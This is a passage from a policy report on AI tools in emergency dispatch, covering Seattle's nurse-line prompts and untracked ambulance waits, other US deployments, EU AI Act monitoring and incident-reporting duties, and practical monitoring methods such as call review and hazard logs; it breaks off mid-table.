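Seattle's nurse line worked this way. AMR generally paid a penalty when its ambulances arrived late. According to Steen, an ambulance was late if it took more than 11.5 minutes, and the penalties for 2022 came to $1.4 million. That same year, the Fire Department changed the contract to exempt ambulances ordered by a nurse from both the time standards and the tracking.

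Most callers who reached the nurses still went to hospital by ambulance. The exemption might have mattered little if the nurses had dealt with nearly everyone by telephone. Lisa Herbold, who chaired the council's public safety committee in 2022 and supported the nurse line, told Beekman she had not known that most callers still went by ambulance or that the ambulances would have less oversight. She would have objected if she had known that the city would stop tracking the waits.

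A wrong prompt could hurt someone. For example, a woman in the early stages of sepsis might ring 911 and say she feels weak and shivery. The software suggests the nurse line, and a busy dispatcher agrees. The nurse realises that she needs a hospital and orders an ambulance, which comes three hours later, when she is far more ill. The city has no record that the delay harmed her, and the Fire Department counts her as a successful transfer.

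Steen reports that the city had no tracking data for an estimated 9,000 transferred calls. At the hearing, a presenter said of a transferred call, "It's gone." Scoggins told the committee that tracking was up to AMR, because these callers had lower-level problems and were now outside the city's system. That reasoning assumes that every transfer was correct, which tracking would help to check. Relying on AMR for tracking also leaves the records with a company that pays no penalty when ambulances for these calls are late.

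Some other cities with nurse lines have kept time standards for ambulances that nurses recommend, and automatically upgrade delayed responses. Councilmember Bob Kettle, who chairs the committee, wants Seattle to track the waits and consider setting standards. AMR would have to agree, because it signed a new five-year contract in September 2025. Scoggins told Beekman that the department had not yet asked AMR.

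The city may have the technical means to find out, without a new contract, how ill transferred patients were when a crew or a hospital finally saw them. The University of Washington Department of Emergency Medicine's *Data system gives EMS leaders real-time insight into 911 response* (2026) describes a system, built with the city, that connects dispatch data with patient care records. The Fire Department, AMR and the city's hospitals also use the same medical records software, according to the Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026). Nobody has said that the university's evaluation will examine how ill these patients were.

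Such a study should analyze prompted and unprompted transfers separately. If patients transferred after a prompt turned out to be sicker than the others, investigators should examine the software first. The comparison would be more reliable if the software also hid a random share of its prompts, as in the Swedish trial. A search of crews' and hospitals' records would still miss patients who never reached a crew or a hospital.

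### Pamela Hogan

Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, called 911 in 2022. The dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, and she waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, despite calling 911 back several times. She was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR, alleging that she never received care. Both denied the allegations, partly because it was unclear exactly when she had died and whether the wait had killed her. AMR settled in the summer of 2026. AMR's contract with the city had allowed the wait, and the terms have not changed.

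The live prompts began in December 2023, so they cannot have influenced the decision to transfer her. Her case shows how badly a transfer can go, whoever suggests it. It is relevant to the prompts because the department credited them with sending more callers to the same line under the same terms, but it is not evidence that the prompts harmed anyone. Hogan's wait may have been a rare exception, but the city cannot know because it does not collect the figures.

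An incident database nevertheless links her death to the software. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the database, which compiles reports of harm from AI. *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* says the AI's use since December 2023 has contributed to delayed responses and "at least one wrongful death lawsuit", and it lists death as a type of harm. The text is labelled "AI generated", and a notice warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view.

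The mistake probably arose because Beekman's June article covers the prompts and the lawsuit together, since both concern the nurse line. Comparing the dates the article gives for each would have exposed it. A researcher who used the database to count deaths involving dispatch AI would get at least one too many.

### A public audit of the older software

Seattle already had a procedure that could have revealed the prompts in 2023. A city ordinance requires the council to approve surveillance technologies and the city auditor to review their use every year. The ordinance covered the Fire Department's ordinary dispatch software, which recommends what kind of vehicle to send based on the caller's problem and location. The council approved that software in 2021, with a public report on its uses and risks.

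Garcia and Jones (2022), in *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*, found that the department generally complied with the terms of that approval, but made 19 recommendations. The department had kept all its dispatch data since 2003, contrary to state and local retention rules. It had no data-sharing agreements with the organisations that received the data. It had not begun an analysis of equity measures that the council had asked for, and its published costs left out staff. The auditors also found 22 concerns raised by the public, and the department addressed 18 of them during the audit.

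The city never assessed Corti's prompts under this ordinance. The ordinance exempts information that people knowingly and voluntarily provide, for example to get a city service. Fire and technology officials had already questioned whether most of the older software's data should count as surveillance. Garcia and Jones thought the exemption could cover what callers say about themselves, but not what they say about other people, who are the subject of many emergency calls. Nobody had told callers about the AI, so it is also hard to argue that they knowingly gave it information.

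However, an audit like this one would probably have missed the most dangerous errors. Garcia and Jones examined privacy, data handling and compliance, but did not test whether the dispatch software recommended the right vehicle. The public would have learned from a similar review of Corti's prompts that they existed, what they cost and what the department had promised about bias. Finding out how many sick people the prompts sent to the nurse line would also have required a clinical study.

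The department has since put another Corti product through a fuller public review. In August 2026 it planned to begin a pilot of an app that transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients and picks out medical details for the record. According to the Seattle Fire Department's published assessment, crews tell patients about the app and do not use it if a patient objects. They correct the transcript, then check the details again before copying them into the record. Errors in the transcript or the details can be serious, but the crew is with the patient and can catch them. The prompts, which can affect whether a crew is sent at all, had no comparable review.

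Even this assessment has little detail on measurement. The answer to a question about which metrics the department will use is that the department and Corti will work together on any analysis, with no metrics named.

### New Orleans

New Orleans' software for sorting calls about road crashes became news in the summer of 2026, when a Shreveport Times headline said AI would answer the city's emergency calls "instead of a human". The article said the tool would not replace dispatchers, but many readers were still alarmed. One asked what would happen to a caller who had to pretend to order a pizza because it wasn't safe to speak openly.

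The 911 agency replied that the tool, made by Carbyne, has a much narrower use. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) reports that the tool can run only when every call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash the agency already knows about. It can offer information or updates to callers reporting that crash, and it sends all other callers to a person. The agency also said it had safeguards to let callers reach a person when they needed one.

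These limits greatly reduce the number of people who could be harmed, and Seattle's prompts, which cover every medical call, have no such limits. Some risk remains, because a circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 12.5 hectares. In a dense neighbourhood that area includes many homes, and the worried reader's pizza caller could be in one of them. The tool could also match a call to the right crash and still do harm if the caller was reporting that a passenger had stopped breathing. A red team could write test calls for both cases in an afternoon.

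The agency's reply corrected the public's idea of what the tool does but did not show how well it works. The agency's director, Karl Fasold, said the agency had used the tool for about two years. That should be long enough to count how many callers the tool wrongly treated as duplicates, but the agency does not appear to have published that count or any other evaluation.

### Onondaga County and Snohomish County

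In October 2026 a union representing workers at the 911 centre in Onondaga County, New York, sued to stop the county from using AI to answer certain non-emergency calls (Moss, 2026, *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls*). The suit does not establish that the software has mishandled a call, and neither side appears to have published an evaluation of it. A lawsuit can still help outsiders if it goes far enough, because a court can order a county to produce contracts and test results that it would not otherwise release.

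Snohomish County, north of Seattle, launched its own non-emergency voice agent on the day of a severe storm. According to county figures in FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*, the line received roughly 2,500 calls in the first 48 hours, triple the usual volume, and 400 callers got automated texts about utility services. The agent may have spared many people a long wait, but these figures measure activity and do not show how many of the 400 wanted something else. They also provide little evidence about how the agent performs in an ordinary week, when fewer callers would be asking about the same power cuts.

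### From cases to rates

Case reports are useful for showing the order in which decisions went wrong. In Seattle, the Fire Department stopped tracking certain ambulance waits in 2022, then in late 2023 added software that encouraged dispatchers to put more callers in the untracked group. Each decision may have seemed sensible to the people who made it, and testing the software's accuracy would not have revealed how the two combined. According to the same reporting, nobody acted on a warning from 2019, and the city listed a pilot as finished while its software was still in use.

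Reported cases are a poor guide to how often AI causes problems in emergency services. The public learned of Seattle's prompts because a reporter spent months asking about them. Before June 2026, a database built from news stories would probably have contained nothing about them, despite more than two years of use. Other centres may have similar tools and no local reporter with the time to look. An agency that publishes its errors could also appear in such a database more often than one that keeps no records, and so look more dangerous.

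The Daily Chronicle republished The Seattle Times's article about the memo, and GeekWire summarised the Times's investigation of the prompts, so neither adds new evidence. The accounts of the September hearing by KIRO 7 and Steen are more useful as confirmation, because officials at the hearing publicly acknowledged the lack of tracking.

Databases can also get basic facts wrong. The OECD's *New Orleans Used AI to Answer 911 Calls Without Public Disclosure* gives the period of use as three years, whereas Fasold said about two, and its title resembles the headline that the agency had disputed. The entry usefully classes the case as a hazard, meaning that harm was plausible, rather than an incident, because no harm had been reported. But if a city does not look for harm, a case could keep that label even if the software had hurt many patients.

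A list of AI cases also can't show whether AI makes emergency services more dangerous, since services without it fail too. For example, *Former Seattle 911 manager says he warned city about deadly dispatch problem* (Beekman, 2022) describes a practice of flagging certain addresses as dangerous for crews, based on information that could be wrong. The practice had allegedly led to a man's death from a heart attack, and the city was still using it more than a year later.

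To estimate how often patients come to serious harm while waiting, Seattle would have to start from the transfers and find out what happened to the patients. Reviewers could trace a random sample of 300 transfers through AMR and hospital records. If they found no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 90 people among 9,000 transfers. That upper limit would be uncomfortably high, but the city currently cannot give one.

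## What the law requires after deployment

A European city that ran prompts like Seattle's would eventually have a legal duty to monitor them. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include, under point 5(d) of Annex III as reproduced by SpringLex, AI intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls", to dispatch police, fire or medical crews or set their priority, or to triage emergency patients. Most of these duties do not apply yet, and American 911 centres have no general equivalent.

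### Which tools are high-risk

The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a set of examples, treats software as high-risk if it listens to a live call and helps the call-taker judge how severe the emergency is. That description fits the Copenhagen detector and probably Seattle's prompts. Software can be high-risk even when a person makes the decision, as in another example where a tool flags waiting calls that look life-threatening and a call-taker decides what to do about them.

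Transcription falls outside point 5(d), even when the software also picks out keywords, because it does not evaluate or classify the call. This distinction is easy to apply but does not closely match the risk, since Harrington's tests showed that a transcript can reverse what a speaker said or lose a place name. However, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Commission's draft guidelines would treat a whole system as high-risk if one of its modules has a listed use. A centre that buys a detector with built-in transcription would then have more protection than one that buys transcription alone.

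Training simulators like Nashville's are also outside. A voice agent on a non-emergency line is harder to place because it answers routine questions but also has to recognise emergency calls and transfer them, which looks a lot like classifying calls.

### The provider's duties

Under the Act, the company that supplies a system is its provider and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, with regular reviews that include findings from monitoring.

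Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance, and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The data "may be provided by deployers" (*Article 72*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), which matters because the provider of a cardiac arrest detector does not hold the patients' outcomes. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risk, but Article 72 sets no sample size, frequency or minimum sensitivity. An undemanding regulator might accept a plan that tracks only alerts and so never finds the arrests the system missed.

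Many providers also depend on another company's language model. The amended Article 25 requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier specifies the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. A provider could use this to insist on notice of model updates, which many model companies do not otherwise give.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to a national authority. These include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of fundamental rights. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did, and the Act also sets outer limits, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, a law firm's copy of the relevant articles, reproduces:

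| Incident | Latest report after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The first report can be incomplete, but the provider must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Software companies could easily break this rule by accident. An engineer who hears of a fault will want to fix it immediately, and if nobody has kept the old version, investigators may be unable to reproduce the error.

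Deciding what counts as an incident will often be difficult. If a detector misses a cardiac arrest and the patient dies, it would be hard to say that the detector caused the death, since the patient might have died anyway. A voice agent that turns away a stroke patient is a much clearer case. In either case, the reporting deadline starts to run only when somebody becomes aware of the harm. If a city does not track what happens to the callers it transfers to a nurse line, it may never learn of any harm to report.

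### The deployer's duties

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it operates and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authority. According to the wording quoted by Blue Note Logic, a compliance website, a deployer must report a serious incident immediately to the provider, and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73's reporting rules apply to the deployer instead, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*.

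Six months of logs is too little for a small centre, which may need more than a year of cardiac arrests to detect a serious fall in sensitivity. A centre that deleted its logs after six months without matching them to outcomes would lose much of the evidence. The duty to keep logs also covers only those under the deployer's control, and a hosted product may store its scores on the provider's servers. A centre's contract should therefore give it access to the logs and set a longer retention period.

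Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it, and to update the assessment when it goes out of date. A new version that handled some languages worse would be a good reason for an update.

Checking for such differences can require sensitive data, such as patients' ethnic origin. Since July 2026, Article 4a has allowed deployers to use these data when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, but it does not require them to check for bias. One condition is that nobody else may receive or access the data. Centres therefore cannot pool raw records under this article, though they could probably still share summary results, as the two British hospital trusts did.

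### The police exemption

The monitoring duties of providers and deployers do not cover the "sensitive operational data" of law-enforcement authorities. The Act defines this as data that relate to preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes and whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Ambulance and fire services cannot use this exemption, and data from a call to the police about a loud party would rarely qualify.

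A recording of a woman reporting that her husband has a knife might well qualify for the exemption, because it could become evidence. If the police withhold such calls, the provider will monitor its system mostly on less serious ones and could miss a fault that affects calls about violent crime. A police force can still review the withheld calls itself, and could give the provider error counts without the recordings.

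### Whether the Act requires red-teaming

No article explicitly requires the provider or deployer of a dispatch tool to carry out red-teaming. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but this testing is mandatory only before the system goes on the market or into service. Later testing depends on what the provider's continuing risk management requires. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, and a provider could hardly demonstrate that without attempting some attacks.

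The explicit duty to conduct and document adversarial testing is in Article 55 and applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Annex XI gives red-teaming as an example of such testing. A company might build a voice agent on one of these models, but testing the model does not show whether the agent transfers a caller who is whispering. The preamble to the 2026 amendment also mentions red-teaming, but only to protect people who test whether systems can produce child sexual abuse material.

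### What applies now

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, which include emergency-call tools. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, including Articles 9 and 26.

Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone, so they apply from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of regulations, lists them as in force since that date, though it refers only to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

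Articles 72 and 73 have almost no effect on emergency-call tools until December 2027 because of other parts of the Act. Article 72 requires the provider to check compliance with the requirements in Chapter III, which do not apply yet. Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is also postponed. Article 111 matters more because it exempts high-risk systems already on the market or in service when Chapter III begins to apply, unless their design changes significantly on or after that date. That group includes every tool European dispatch centres use today and any tool launched before December 2027. The most natural reading is that no provider of such a tool has to file an Article 73 report yet, though a court might disagree, and a cautious provider could report deaths anyway.

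Providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. A system intended only for private ambulance companies has no such deadline. Whether a system counts as older depends on when the first unit of its model went on the market. A company that sold a detector to one city in November 2027 could therefore sell the same design to fifty more in 2029 without meeting the new requirements until August 2030.

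This gives providers a reason not to make significant improvements to old products, because doing so would make all the duties apply at once. Under such a rule, a company in Epic's position might have delayed the second version of its sepsis model or described the changes as minor.

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amendment keeps the plans compulsory but replaces the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin.

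Some other duties already apply. According to the National Law Review, since 2 August 2026 people have had to be told when they are dealing with an AI system, which is relevant to voice agents. Providers and deployers must also support their staff's understanding of AI, though the amendment removed the earlier duty to ensure that it was "sufficient".

### The case for and against the delay

The EU postponed the rules mainly because companies lacked the technical standards that would tell them how to comply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that industry and member states had raised serious concerns about the missing standards. Many governments were also late in naming the authorities to enforce the Act. By July 2026, only a few had notified the Commission of their central contact point, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act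 Implementation Timeline*. Without the delay, a small company selling a stroke detector might have paid for an assessment in 2026 and had to repeat it once the standards appeared. Some companies might have withdrawn useful tools.

The main argument against the delay is that centres are using these systems on real callers now. For many tools, the wait is also longer than the official 16 months. Under the old dates, a detector launched in September 2026 would have had to comply from its first day. Now, if its design stays the same and its customers are public authorities, it has until August 2030, nearly four years. The amendment did not change the 2030 deadline, but products launched during the 16-month delay can now qualify for it.

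In comments published by the Council of the European Union, one member state backed fixed deadlines but wanted guidance at least six months before the rules applied. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement of the Act.

There is a strong case for delaying the formal assessment of new systems, which needs standards, but a much weaker one for delaying the duties to keep logs and report deaths. The Commission published a draft reporting form in September 2025, and a centre can keep its detector's scores for six months without a technical standard. The EU could have introduced those duties on time in any country that had an authority to receive the reports.

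### The United States and the United Kingdom

The nearest American equivalent is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. AI used for safety-critical functions of emergency services is presumed to qualify. Federal agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, train and oversee the staff who use them, and give people affected a way to appeal. They must also keep monitoring for changes in the system, its data or its setting. An agency that cannot meet these conditions must stop using the system unless it grants a waiver.

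The memorandum does not bind local 911 centres, because OMB directs federal agencies and the centres belong to cities, counties and states. It could apply to a dispatch centre in a national park. A city could copy the memorandum's conditions into a contract, but the federal government would not check whether the city followed them.

State law fills a little of the gap. A Texas law in force since January 2026 requires government bodies to tell people when they are interacting with AI, which seems to cover a city's voice agent. Another Texas law, from 2025, calls for minimum standards for AI that makes, or is a controlling factor in, decisions about access to government services. These standards, which extend to local governments, must include a documented assessment before launch and after any material change. That is close to the retesting an emergency centre needs. But a city could argue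 that prompts like Seattle's are not a controlling factor, because a dispatcher makes each decision. Local rules can have similar gaps, as Seattle's surveillance ordinance did.

Some dispatch software may also be a medical device, which would make it subject to regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Federal law exempts software that gives a health professional recommendations along with reasons that the professional can independently review, provided it does not analyse medical images or signals. A cardiac arrest detector that flashes a warning without reasons does not fit that exemption well. The FDA also said in its 2022 guidance that professionals making time-critical decisions are unlikely to have time for such a review. In addition, a dispatcher may not be a health professional. However, the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that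 asks about symptoms and recommends a suitable type of health facility. A prompt that suggests a nurse line is closer to that kind of software. Ordinary transcription software is unlikely to count as a device.

If a tool is a medical device, its manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the product. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one and what risks they carry. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, while other significant changes need a fresh review. Under a similar rule in the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after launch do not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them and had them assessed at the outset.

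The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Software with a medical purpose comes under its medical device regulations, which since June 2025 have placed stronger duties on manufacturers in Great Britain to monitor their devices and report incidents. NHS services also have their own clinical safety standards. Public bodies in Great Britain have a continuing equality duty. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. A British ambulance service could face the same objection if it relied entirely on a supplier's assurances about how well the software handles different accents.

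### One update under two sets of rules

Suppose a city ambulance service has used a cardiac arrest detector since 2025. In March 2028 the supplier replaces the speech recogniser and retrains the model, and the detector starts missing more arrests when callers have strong accents. On 1 June the service's clinical lead listens to a call in which the detector gave no alert. The dispatcher, who had come to rely on the alerts, sent an ambulance without sirens, and the patient died.

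In the EU, nearly everything depends on whether the March update was a significant change in design. It probably was, though the supplier could argue the product has the same purpose and the same screen. If the change was significant, the supplier should have put the new version through the full assessment before release. The clinical lead must tell the supplier immediately and then the authority. The supplier has to report the death by 11 June, or sooner if it suspects the detector caused it. The supplier must not overwrite the faulty version before informing the authority, which then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The service should still have its logs from March, because the six-month minimum has not run out.

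If the change was not significant, none of these duties applies until August 2030. The city would have to rely on its contract and on any other law that covers the product, such as the rules for medical devices.

In the United States, the outcome depends mainly on whether the detector is a medical device. If it is, retraining might fall within an approved change plan, but a new speech recogniser might need a fresh review. FDA rules also require ambulance providers to report deaths in which a device may have played a part. The service would have ten working days, until 15 June, to notify the FDA and the manufacturer. The manufacturer would generally have 30 days to report after learning of the death. If a police department ran the 911 centre, the reporting rules for ambulance providers would probably not apply to it.

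If the detector is not a device, no federal AI rule requires anyone to report the death. In Texas, the supplier's update might count as a material change that calls for a new assessment, but only if the detector was a controlling factor in what the dispatcher sent.

Neither the EU nor the United States expressly requires the ambulance service to rerun its own test calls when an update arrives. A few dozen test calls in March from people with strong local accents might have exposed the fault before the patient's family rang.

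## What emergency services do in practice

The law sets few rules for checking AI after launch, so in most places this work depends on dispatch centre managers, their suppliers and their professional associations. These groups have published much more about how many centres are adopting AI than about how anyone monitors it.

### What the surveys count

The finding that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI comes from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, which Carey reported on 3 December 2026. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) attributes its higher figure to a survey by APCO International, a professional association for emergency communications workers, and RapidSOS, a company that sells technology to 911 centres. Both articles very probably describe the same survey, since the second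 appeared a day after the first and they list the same three priorities: transcription, non-emergency calls and translation. If so, about a quarter of centres are "exploring" AI but have not yet begun to evaluate it.

The 42% includes both centres that already use AI and centres that are still considering it, and only the first group has anything to monitor. If APCO and RapidSOS had picked 740 centres at random, the margin of error would be about 3.6 percentage points. If they invited their own members and customers, people interested in AI were probably more likely to answer, and no formula corrects for that. The headline results cover adoption, preferred uses and broad agreement that AI will never replace human staff, but not how many centres measure their AI's errors.

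Vendors also helped run two other large surveys. NENA's *ICYMI* (2025) announced the results of a yearly survey that NENA, an association of 911 professionals, runs with Carbyne, which makes the New Orleans call-sorting software. According to Police1, it had 1,379 respondents, and NENA's summary noted an increased openness to AI. PowerDMS, which sells policy and training software, reported in *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI* that agencies were adopting AI without consistent policies or training. PowerDMS has an interest in that finding, but Seattle's experience makes it easy to believe. Nearly 60% of the PowerDMS survey's 1,975 respondents, who also included police, prison, fire and ambulance staff, reported staff shortages, so many agencies would struggle to find someone to do the monitoring.

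A more useful survey would cover when and how each centre last caught its AI making a mistake, because a centre that has never caught any is probably not checking for them.

### What suppliers disclose

In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND identified 1,179 AI products from 717 companies that could help people prepare for, respond to or recover from disasters. They used language models to collect public information about each product, then checked it with automated tools and human reviewers. Emergency management is broader than answering emergency calls, so many of these products would never be used in a dispatch centre.

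Jensen and colleagues found that verifiable assurance about how companies govern their AI was rare. One product in five cannot work without another product, so a centre may have to trace a fault to a company it has never dealt with. Most products stop working without an internet connection, and 68% of the companies do not advertise 24-hour technical help. Some may still offer it by contract, but a centre should find out before its voice agent fails overnight.

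The researchers did not test the products or observe anyone using them, and a company may do careful monitoring without mentioning it on its website. But a buyer who relies on public information usually cannot tell which companies are careful.

### What practitioners find difficult

The most detailed account of monitoring in practice comes from NIST. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees. The workshops covered AI in general, with an emphasis on generative systems. The researchers sorted monitoring into six categories, which the table applies to a dispatch centre:

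| Category | What it covers | Possible measure in a dispatch centre |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of confirmed cardiac arrests that the detector flagged |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistently available | Share of calls that the software processed |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | How often dispatchers follow correct and false alerts |
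| Security | Weakness to attack and misuse | Whether a caller can talk the voice agent out of a transfer |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | Share of calls with logs kept for the required time |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether some groups of residents have stopped calling |

A centre needs to assess several of these categories because a good result in one can hide a bad result in another. Copenhagen's detector did well on functionality, but its servers were down for a quarter of the calls and its alerts did little to help dispatchers. Compared with the literature, a larger share of the workshop comments concerned human factors and a smaller share concerned security. The Copenhagen and Swedish trials suggest that the workshop participants' priorities were about right.

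Attendees complained that they often lacked good ground truth to check a system against. They wanted agreed thresholds for how far performance could change before somebody had to act, and some did not know what the plan was if monitoring found a problem. They also asked who was responsible for monitoring and who had to fix any problems. In a dispatch centre, the supplier and the supervisors may each assume that the other is watching for errors.

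Attendees repeatedly raised the cost of computing and staff. One warned that an organisation with too few AI experts could have "blind spots and overconfidence". Another said suppliers have little reason to build monitoring tools unless customers will pay extra for them. Asking users for feedback is cheap, but attendees expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Dispatchers with another call waiting are even less likely to fill one in.

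Rao and colleagues based their report on notes of what invited experts said, so it is good evidence that these obstacles exist but does not show how common they are. It also offers few solutions, though finding them was not its purpose.

### The figures that centres publish

Some attendees mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where it is easiest to look, and published results from 911 centres are a fair example. NTIA held a symposium, visited four sites and interviewed 14 leaders for a paper that presents AI to centre directors as an essential tool. The paper reports that AI cut non-emergency call volume by up to 40% at Jeffcom 911 in Colorado and by 36% on average in Monterey County.

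Those are large savings for busy staff, but a voice agent that wrongly turned away a third of its callers would produce much the same figure. A centre could make the figure more informative by also reporting how many callers rang back within a day and whether calls to 911 rose as calls to the other line fell. Both need only telephone records. None of the centres described so far appears to regularly publish its AI's error rates.

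Professional guidance may improve this. In October 2025 APCO began work on a standard for bringing AI into emergency communications centres. APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* lists the standard's planned topics as the problems centres face, training, cybersecurity, ethics and law, staff mental health, and implementation. Monitoring is not on the list, though the working group could cover it under implementation. APCO also has commercial ties to the industry, and in June 2026 it announced a partnership with GovWorx to put APCO's call protocols into GovWorx's software. Such partnerships probably teach APCO a lot about the products, but could make it awkward to write strict rules for its partners.

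### Adding AI to call review

Centres don't have to wait for a new standard, because many already review calls in a way that could catch an AI tool's everyday mistakes. An American standard that APCO and NENA published in 2015 recommends reviewing at least 2% of calls. A typical review goes like this:

1. A reviewer picks finished calls at random, then adds certain kinds, such as cardiac arrests and calls that led to complaints.
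2. The reviewer listens to each recording and scores whether the call-taker confirmed the address, asked the required questions and sent the right help. Mistakes that could hurt somebody count for more than an abrupt tone.
3. A second reviewer scores some of the same calls, to check that the marks do not depend on who gives them.
4. The call-taker gets feedback, and managers look for mistakes that many staff are making.

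To cover AI, the centre could add four questions to the form: what the software produced, whether it was right, whether the call-taker followed it, and, if it was wrong, whether anyone noticed during the call. The reviewer should score the call from the recording before looking at the software's output, so that the output doesn't influence the score. The last question may be the most valuable, since agencies often defend their AI by saying that a person will catch its mistakes.

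Ordinary call review works well for monitoring common errors but poorly for rare ones. A centre with 100,000 calls a year would review 2,000 of them. If a transcription tool got 3% of addresses wrong, reviewers would find about 60 errors, enough to place the true rate between roughly 2.3% and 3.7%. But at Copenhagen's rate, the 2,000 calls would include only about 13 cardiac arrests, far too few to judge a tool that detects them.

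Automated review needs particular care. If a transcription tool drops the "not" from "he's not breathing", the reviewing software may mark the call-taker down for giving CPR instructions when, according to the transcript, the man was breathing. People still need to listen to a sample of the recordings to catch such errors.

### Hazard logs in the English health service

Reviewing calls turns up errors that have happened. The English health service has a pair of safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, that also make organisations plan for errors that have not. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 to the health organisations that use it. An ambulance service introducing a stroke detector would work through DCB0160 roughly as follows:

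1. The service appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in managing risk.
2. Staff write a hazard log. It lists each way the detector could harm a patient, with the likely causes, and builds on what the manufacturer has found.
3. They rate how severe each hazard is and how likely, and combine the two into a risk score.
4. They add controls, such as a design change or an extra question for callers, and score the risk that remains.
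5. They set out the evidence that the system is safe enough in a safety case report, which the clinical safety officer has to approve.
6. After launch they record safety incidents, and they revise the log and the report when the system changes.

One entry in the log might cover a caller whose speech is slurred or heavily accented, so that the detector gives no alert and the ambulance comes late. A sensible control would be for call-takers to ask the standard stroke questions whether or not an alert appears. The service could review calls to measure how often they do, and require the safety officer to investigate if the share falls below 95%. It would then have the threshold, the named person and the plan that the NIST workshops found missing. The standards do not supply the 95% figure, so the service has to choose it.

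Listing a problem in a hazard log does not fix it. In 1992, London's ambulance service launched its dispatch system despite knowing of 81 problems in it. The safety officer therefore needs the power to delay a launch or an update. The standards cover health services, not police or fire services, but a fire department or an American 911 centre could copy the method.

### Introducing a tool in stages

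A gradual launch limits how many callers a fault can reach. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that Westcomm Regional Dispatch planned a phased rollout. For a tool that sends alerts to dispatchers, the phases could be these:

1. The tool runs in shadow mode on live calls for long enough to include a busy weekend and, if possible, more than one season.
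2. A few trained dispatchers see its alerts, on shifts when a supervisor is free to watch.
3. All dispatchers see the alerts, but only for one kind of call.
4. The centre extends the tool to other calls one kind at a time.

Before each phase, the centre should decide which results would let it continue and which would send it back. Otherwise the launch tends to go ahead on the planned date whatever the results. The records from shadow mode also give the centre a baseline for later monitoring.

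Shadow mode works less well for a voice agent, because what a caller says depends on what the agent asks. The centre can play the agent the start of a recorded call and see whether it would have transferred the caller, but it can't tell how the rest of the conversation would have gone. After tests with simulated callers, the safest next step is probably to let the agent take a small number of real calls while a call-taker listens, ready to interrupt.

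Centres commonly start with non-emergency calls, according to the New Orleans agency's account in an NTIA fact sheet. New Orleans started with 911 calls about vehicle accidents because it wanted a rapid return on its investment. Mistakes on those calls can be more dangerous, but they are also easier to detect, because a crash usually has other callers and an ambulance or police crew whose reports can show whether the tool was right. When a voice agent handles a non-emergency call, often nobody checks what the caller's problem really was. Starting with these calls therefore lowers the stakes of a typical call, but leaves the centre with little evidence about the most serious error, which is mistaking an emergency for a routine enquiry.

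### Who can see what

No single organisation can tell whether an AI tool is working, because each holds only part of the evidence:

| Organisation | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
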